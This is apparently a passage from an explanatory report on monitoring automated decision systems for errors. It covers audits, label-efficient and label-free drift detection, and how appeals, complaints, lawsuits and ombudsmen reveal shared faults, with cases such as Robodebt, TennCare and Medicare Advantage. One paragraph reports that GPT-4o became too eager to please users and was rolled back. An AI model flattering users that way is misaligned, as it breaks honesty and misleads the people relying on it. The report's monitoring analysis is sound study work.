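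Audits miss a fault whenever auditors apply the pipeline's own wrong rule or read its wrong data, such as the invented benefit agency's faulty pay figures. An auditor of Robodebt who checked whether staff had averaged the income correctly would have approved nearly every false debt. Auditing 2,000 cases a day this way gives no more information about the fault than auditing 200.

A small audit that uses outside evidence is better than a larger one that doesn't. If staff check only 20 decisions a day, one per segment, but compare each with a payslip, the simple formula gives a delay of about 74 days in detecting the rise to 12%. That is slow, but 200 audits a day without payslips would never reveal a payroll error. Staff can also test the auditors by planting cases in which the payslip contradicts the pipeline's data.

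Pinterest's audit has a similar limit. Its experts judge content by the written policy, so the audit can show that the language model departs from the policy but not that the policy is wrong.

### Combining a few true labels with many from a model

In machine learning, a label is the right answer to a case. Labels are often expensive and can arrive late. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a framework for responding to changes in a live model's error rate, calculates accuracy only up to the most recent date for which labels exist. If auditors take five days to judge a case, every delay in the worked example grows by five days.

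Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to get more information from each true label. They have another model label many cases, then use a few true labels to correct its bias. Suppose a language model judges 10,000 of the pipeline's decisions and marks 4% as wrong. On the 200 decisions that auditors also judge, it marks 3.5% as wrong and the auditors mark 2.5%. The model seems to overstate the error rate by one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 3%.

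The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the model is, as long as the true labels are right and the labelled cases are a random sample of the same stream. A good model makes the estimate more precise, so the alarm can come earlier.

Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 model-made labels at each time step. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the allowed level at step 600. Their alarm went off at about step 760, and an alarm that used only the true labels went off at about step 800. In a test with a language model that answered increasingly difficult questions, the error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. Their alarm went off at about step 500 and the true-label alarm at about step 530. The model-made labels shortened the delay by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, much less than dividing the audits by segment did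 in the worked example. In the question-answering test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest.

Zhang and colleagues guarantee an upper limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is 25% in most of their tests. That is high for an organisation that would stop a pipeline after an alarm. Their method also tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a new fault raises the average slowly after a long period of good performance. If the pipeline in the worked example had run at 2% for a year and then rose to 2.5%, the average would need another year to pass 2.25%. A CUSUM avoids this because it cannot fall below zero.

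If the labelling model makes the same mistake as the pipeline, the estimate remains correct, but the fault shows up only in the true labels. Zhang and colleagues' method relies less on the model's labels when they are a poor guide to the true errors, so it should detect such a fault roughly as fast as an audit alone. It can't be faster, because the model adds no information about the fault.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates how often a language model fails by combining a few human labels with the verdicts of a second model, the judge. It makes explicit assumptions about how often the judge is wrong, which make the estimate more precise but slightly biased. In tests on synthetic and real data, the method improved on existing ones, most of all when human labels were scarce. A version that allowed for different error patterns in different groups of cases did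 better still. A new fault could break the assumptions, though. For example, a judge that normally catches at least 70% of failures might catch none of those caused by a data field that it misreads in the same way as the pipeline.

### Estimating errors without any labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, propose an alarm that needs no labels from the live stream. They train a second model on old labelled cases to predict where the main model makes large errors. The second model then flags live cases where it predicts a large error, and the alarm goes off when the flagged share rises too far.

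The second model can be inaccurate as long as it ranks most risky cases above most safe ones. The limit on false alarms relies on the assumption that the share of cases flagged by mistake doesn't grow after launch. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always hold exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

They tested the alarm on four datasets, including house prices and credit applications. They removed most of one group from the main model's training data, so that the model did badly on that group, and then gradually brought it back. The alarm detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% false alarms.

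They also tested changes that occurred naturally. For each US state, they trained a model on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years up to 2018. The alarm detected only 48% of the harmful changes, although just 2% of its alarms were false. It may do even worse on a new kind of fault, because in the artificial tests the researchers removed the groups only from the main model's training data, so the second model could learn from labelled examples of the failures it was supposed to predict. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, a different label-free alarm never went off.

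*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports 30% to 70% better results than earlier methods at estimating a model's error after its input data changes, with the largest gains when the change does the most harm. But every label-free method has to assume something about how the new cases differ from the old ones. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis, says that accurately estimating the lost performance is infeasible without added assumptions. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), which itself proposes a label-free method, makes the same point.

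### When the right answers change

The usual assumption behind label-free methods is that the mix of cases may change but the right answer for a given case does not. For example, more seasonal workers may apply, but the correct payment for a seasonal worker stays the same. Such a method can then detect that cases of a type the model handles badly have become more common.

Suppose parliament lets claimants earn $200 a fortnight, up from $100, before they lose benefits, and nobody updates the invented agency's software. The shop assistant should now receive 400 − 0.5 × (300 − 200) = $350, but the agency still pays her $300. Her form, wages and benefit are the same as a fortnight earlier. A model that predicts errors from these data will therefore make the same prediction, even though every claimant who earns more than $100 receives too little. Researchers call this concept drift, a change in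 the relation between the inputs and the right answers, and the thesis on monitoring concludes that identifying it inherently requires labels.

Even with labels, concept drift can be hard to tell from other changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that standard two-sample tests cannot directly test whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. It suggests first testing whether the mix of outcomes has shifted and, if not, comparing inputs and outcomes together. Staff who have enough labels for each outcome can also compare the cases within it. Where labels are scarce, the paper suggests substitutes from rules of thumb, knowledge bases or other models, but a substitute based on the old $100 rule would mark the outdated payments as correct.

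The payroll error is different again, because it corrupted the data on the way in but left the relation between true pay and the right payment unchanged. An input monitor can detect this without labels, but a model that predicts errors may miss it, since the agency has always handled claimants with $650 of pay correctly.

The right response also depends on the cause. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* warns that corruption and real drift can look alike to an alarm based on the error rate. Retraining a model on recent cases can help after real drift, but after corruption it fits the model to the faulty data, and the errors may return in a new form once somebody repairs the feed.

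## Appeals, complaints and delayed outcomes as warning signals

People affected by a wrong decision are often the first to notice it because they have outside evidence that auditors lack. In the invented benefit agency example, the shop assistant knows that she earned $300, not $650. But the claimant who phoned on day 4 couldn't tell whether a clerk had mistyped her pay or 14,000 other people had the same problem.

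### Who notices an error and who reports it

Suppose the payroll company had switched to sending weekly pay instead of monthly pay. The agency would read $150 as a fortnight's pay and grant 400 − 0.5 × (150 − 100) = $375, which is $75 too much. The shop assistant might not notice, and if she did, she would have little reason to phone. After 290 days the agency would have overpaid her by nearly $1,600, and it might ask for the money back.

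Some errors draw no complaints because the people concerned see no effect. Ananny mentions the airline TUI, whose software treated adult passengers registered as "Miss" as children and so assumed that each weighed about 35 kg instead of 69 kg. The airline miscalculated the weight of its flights, but the women got their seats as usual.

People who lose a great deal may also be unable to appeal. In March 2019 Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, introduced a new computer system to decide who was eligible. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that programming errors and design defects kept the system from consistently considering every category under which a person might qualify. TennCare's letters still told people that it had considered all of them, which the court found misleading. One category covers certain disabled widows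 between 50 and 65. A woman in that group who believed the letter would have had no reason to think the decision was wrong.

Even when people did appeal, TennCare granted a hearing only if they raised a "valid factual dispute". According to the National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer* (2024), a summary by an advocacy organisation, people in effect had to prove at the outset that they would win. TennCare also refused late appeals from people who said they had never received the notice. An agency with such rules will have few appeals on record even if its software makes many mistakes.

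### Outcomes that an organisation never sees

Organisations can also learn about errors from what happens after a decision, but often for only one of the two possible decisions. A lender finds out whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem, called "selective labels", in *Ground(less) Truth*. Their examples include bail, where re-arrest can be observed only among defendants whom a judge releases.

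Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a week and accepts 800. A fault then lowers the scores of 50 good applicants, so the lender refuses them. The other 750 borrowers repay as usual, so the repayment figures show no problem. If the fault instead raises the scores of 50 bad applicants enough for the lender to accept them, it will eventually see more unpaid loans.

Even this evidence arrives late. If the first instalment is due after a month and the lender counts a loan as bad after a further 90 days without payment, it learns of the first bad loan after about four months. By then it has made roughly 850 bad loans. Counting missed first instalments would give a warning after a month, when the lender has made about 200 bad loans, but this signal is less reliable because some people who miss one instalment pay later.

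The lender could check its refusals by lending to a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse, but this is expensive and slow. Suppose that 30% of refused applicants would fail to repay, and that the lender accepts one in 50 of them. The fault that wrongly refuses 50 good applicants a week would lower that failure rate to about 25%. After a year, the lender would have made about 260 trial loans and seen 65 failures instead of 78, a difference that could still be due to chance.

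A benefit agency can audit its refusals without paying benefits to the refused applicants, because payslips or medical records can establish months later whether they qualified. The agency has to start these audits itself, because a refused applicant who doesn't pursue the claim produces no further data.

### How few people appeal

In US health insurance, people contest only a small share of decisions. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for people in Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. The plans require prior authorisation, or approval in advance, for some treatments. Insurers use both staff and software to decide on these requests. The health policy research organisation KFF gives the latest figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

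KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) gives figures for bills that insurers refused to pay after treatment, under plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov.

| 2024 | Medicare Advantage, approval before treatment | HealthCare.gov plans, in-network bills after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 4.1 million (7.7% of requests) | About 85 million (19% of claims) |
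| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 80.7% | About 34% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all denials | 9.3% | 0.1% |

The gap in appeals probably comes partly from the kind of decision. A patient waiting for an operation has a strong reason to appeal, while some refused bills are duplicates that nobody wants to contest. But many people also don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with marketplace insurance knew they could take a dispute to an outside reviewer. Among all insured adults who had an insurance problem in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal.

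Appeal rates also vary between insurers. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's denials and 19.9% of CVS Health's. If the people affected by a fault appealed at these rates, a fault that caused the same number of denials at both insurers would produce about 12 times as many appeals at CVS Health as at Kaiser.

### Why a high reversal rate is not the error rate

Of all Medicare Advantage denials, 11.5% were appealed, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. If every appeal reached the right result, at least 9.3% of all denials were wrong. The 88.5% that nobody appealed could in principle all have been right or all wrong, so the appeal figures alone allow any error rate between 9% and 98% across all denials.

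A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of the error rate than the share overturned on appeal. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) used a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts and doctors reviewed them and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. In 2014–2016, insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed. The years differ, but the error rate is unlikely to have fallen from anything like 75% to 13% in three years.

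People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. As KFF points out, a doctor may have left out a document and supplied it with the appeal, in which case the insurer could have been right both times.

Appeals miss many errors. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million requests for approval in 2018 and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If the 13% error rate found for another year also held in 2018, about 195,000 denials were wrong, more than twice as many as the appeals corrected.

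A low reversal rate is also weak evidence that the decisions are right. The insurer decides the first appeal itself, and the Inspector General's reviewers found that some insurers had denied requests using criteria that were not in Medicare's rules. An appeal reviewer who used the same criteria would have found nothing to correct. HealthCare.gov customers could take some kinds of dispute to an outside reviewer, but did so in only about 4% of the appeals they lost.

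Reversal rates are more informative for decisions that share a cause. When 98% of the appeals about Facebook's police cartoon succeeded, the other removals of the cartoon were almost certainly wrong as well, because they were copies of one decision. Medicare Advantage denials have thousands of different causes, so successful appeals are weak evidence about the rest. An unusual rate can still suggest where to audit first. Centene denied 12.3% of requests, well above the average, and overturned 95.5% of the denials that people appealed.

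### Counting appeals when they arrive

Appeals can reveal a new fault even if they can't measure the error rate, as long as someone watches for changes in them. Suppose an agency normally receives 400 appeals a week and 20% succeed, resulting in 80 reversals. A fault then causes 10,000 wrong decisions a week. Only 0.5% of the people affected appeal, but 90% of their appeals succeed, so weekly appeals rise from 400 to 450 and reversals from 80 to 125.

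| Weekly count | Normal | With the fault | Typical chance variation | When the rise appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New appeals, all reasons | 400 | 450 | ±20 | At once |
| New appeals, the affected reason only | 20 | 70 | ±4.5 | At once |
| Successful appeals | 80 | 125 | ±9 | Eight weeks later |

The rise in reversals from 80 to 125 is five times the typical variation, far more than chance would produce. But if the agency takes eight weeks to decide an appeal, it makes another 80,000 wrong decisions before that rise appears. New appeals rise eight weeks earlier, but their total is a weak signal because a week with 450 appeals is only somewhat unusual. If the agency sorts appeals by reason and normally receives 20 a week for the affected reason, a jump to 70 is unmistakable.

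The variation in the table applies only if people appeal independently of one another. A news report or a deadline can prompt many appeals at once, so the agency should estimate the normal variation from its own records. If people take three weeks to read a letter and write an appeal, both signals come three weeks later, but the count of new appeals still comes eight weeks before the other.

This signal depends heavily on how many people appeal. At the 0.3% appeal rate of HealthCare.gov customers, the fault would add 30 appeals a week, which would still be easy to see in the count for the relevant appeal reason. At 0.05%, it would add only five. The agency would then need about seven weeks of counts to be fairly sure of a change, and would make 70,000 wrong decisions in that time.

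The number of reversals also understates the fault's size. Each of the 45 extra reversals stands for about 220 wrong decisions, so an agency that treats them as the whole problem misses more than 99% of it.

### Reasons that are too broad

Sorting by reason helps only if the categories are narrow enough. Insurers on HealthCare.gov gave "other" as the reason for 36% of their in-network denials and an administrative reason for another 25%. If the agency's 400 weekly appeals fell into such categories, the extra 50 might raise "other" from 144 to 194, a clear rise that would not identify the cause. At one Arizona insurer, 97% of the reasons were missing prior authorisation or referral, so sorting would barely divide its cases.

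A reason code also records why the software refused a claim, which may not be what went wrong. The invented agency's letters would give "income too high" as the reason for the incorrect lower payments, as they do for thousands of correct ones.

Sorting calls by employer works better for this fault. Suppose 1,000 claimants phone about their payments on a normal day, and about 20 of them work for employers that use the changed payroll software. If 1,000 people are underpaid each day and 5% of them phone, total calls rise to 1,050, which nobody would notice, but calls from those employers' staff rise from about 20 to about 70.

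In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) describe a statistical test that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the population and updates the result with every new report. They tried it on reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US system for collecting such reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers.

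The test covered 29 groups defined by age and sex. When the researchers replayed the reports in the order they had arrived, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version and how strict it was. This would have been between 22 February and 20 April 2021. The researchers had the advantage of hindsight, because they already knew to look for myocarditis, which doctors had first noticed in individual patients.

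A group can also be over-represented because its members report more readily. If β is the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population, and b is how much more readily its members report a problem than the average person, then:

group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β ÷ b

In the invented agency, staff of the affected employers are 2% of claimants but make 70 of the 1,050 calls, or 6.7%, so β is about 3.3. If b, how likely they are to phone about the same problem relative to others, is at most 1.5, they have at least 2.2 times the average rate of problems. The agency can't determine b from the reports alone, so it would have to guess it or estimate it from other data.

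### Journalists, lawyers and ombudsmen

When an organisation doesn't group its complaints, outsiders sometimes do. This happened with the UK State Pension, although the errors there were mostly human. Caseworkers often failed to set reminders to review a pension later, for example when the pensioner turned 80 or a spouse reached pension age. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) reports an estimate that the government had underpaid 134,000 people by more than £1 billion in total, with underpayments dating back to 1985.

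The Department for Work and Pensions sampled payments for errors, but the amount underpaid in any one year was too small for its samples to reveal a serious problem. The National Audit Office found that the department also could not check how many people were complaining about the same issue. From January 2020 Steve Webb, a former pensions minister, and Tanya Jefferies, a journalist at the website This is Money, sent the department examples of underpaid pensioners. In May they published an estimate of the total underpaid. The department began investigating possible errors in April and confirmed the problem in August, when it scanned its whole system for people who might be affected.

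The problem was recognised about 35 years after the earliest known error, but only eight months after two outsiders began to collect cases. Webb had run the pension system as a minister, which probably helped him see that the cases were related. An ordinary pensioner who phoned might have been told, wrongly, that her payment was correct. The delay also made repair harder. The department expected that more than 15,000 of the people it had underpaid, or their heirs, would never be traced or paid, and it normally keeps records for only four years after a death.

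In Tennessee, lawyers grouped individual cases into a class action. According to NCLEJ's *Federal court*, 35 children and adults sued in 2020. Two years later, the court let them represent everyone whom TennCare, the state's Medicaid program, had removed since March 2019, except those who had asked to leave. The court identified 15 questions common to the whole group, including whether the state considered every category of eligibility before ending anyone's coverage. The answer would apply to all of them, whereas an ordinary hearing would have decided only whether one person qualified.

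The court decided 10 of the 15 questions at least partly in the claimants' favour, but not until August 2024, more than five years after the new system started. The agency had detected some of the system-wide errors before the trial, since the judge wrote that it had "sat on its hands for months" before fixing them. The lawsuit mainly served to prove the errors' shared cause in public, including the faults in the appeal process.

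Ombudsmen have the advantage of seeing complaints from many people about many firms. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) looks for systemic issues, meaning problems that affect more people than the one who complained. AFCA's *Systemic Issues Insights Report* (2026) counts 86 detailed investigations in half a year, which concerned 342,194 customers, or about 4,000 per investigation. Refunds came to A$3.4 million, an average of about A$10 per affected customer. Few people would complain about A$10, and some may not have known they had lost anything. When a firm has to compensate customers, AFCA makes sure the firm also pays those who never complained.

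An ombudsman has to sort through many suspected problems. In one year, AFCA identified 1,574 potential systemic issues, referred 225 investigations to firms and resolved 77 issues with them, according to its *Annual Review*. These counts suggest that linking complaints finds real shared errors, but they don't show whether it finds them early. An ombudsman also depends on the information it is given, as Robodebt showed.

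### Public posts and complaint databases

Social media can group complaints without anyone planning it. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became too eager to please, people posted examples, and likes and reposts showed that many others had had the same experience. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that this helped bring about the quick rollback. They add that the fault was unusually likely to go viral because it affected nearly everyone and the examples were often funny or alarming. A fault that mainly affected widows with an incomplete pension record would attract far fewer posts.

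A formal complaints database doesn't guarantee that anyone looks for patterns either. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Outside researchers had found worrying trends in the database, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or new law that had resulted from such patterns. The main purpose of VAERS, by contrast, is to find patterns across reports. Its staff continually look for side effects reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and they have discovered several this way.

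Affected people can also collect the data themselves. Ride-hailing drivers used a system called FairFare to pool records of their pay, and the resulting statistics helped them organise and influenced legislation. Mozilla asked volunteers to report YouTube recommendations that they regretted watching. Their reports showed that people outside the English-speaking world fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its software.

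### Why organisations handle complaints one at a time

An organisation can save money by treating a shared error as a series of separate ones. If each wrong decision in the appeals example costs a claimant $100, refunding the 45 people who win their appeals costs $4,500 a week, while refunding all 10,000 would cost $1 million. Errors can be treated this way even when managers are honest. A complaints team that has to close cases quickly has no reason to check whether the next case has the same cause, and a successful appeal looks like proof that the process works.

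Australian financial firms have a regulatory duty to manage systemic issues they find through complaints, but AFCA found that they still treat complaints mainly as individual cases, according to the law firm Bright Law's summary, *AFCA Systemic Issues Insights Report*. AFCA's next edition again included complaint handling among the problems, along with failures in automation and in moving to new computer systems, according to Bright Law's *AFCA releases latest systemic issues insights*.

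The National Audit Office recommended that the pensions department check whether the cause of each underpayment it detects might affect other people. Staff would then look for related cases whenever they settle one, without waiting for a journalist or a rise in complaints. In the invented agency, the official who took the call on day 4 could have searched for other claimants with the same employer whose recorded pay had more than doubled that fortnight. The search would have returned the caller's colleagues, all with the same error.
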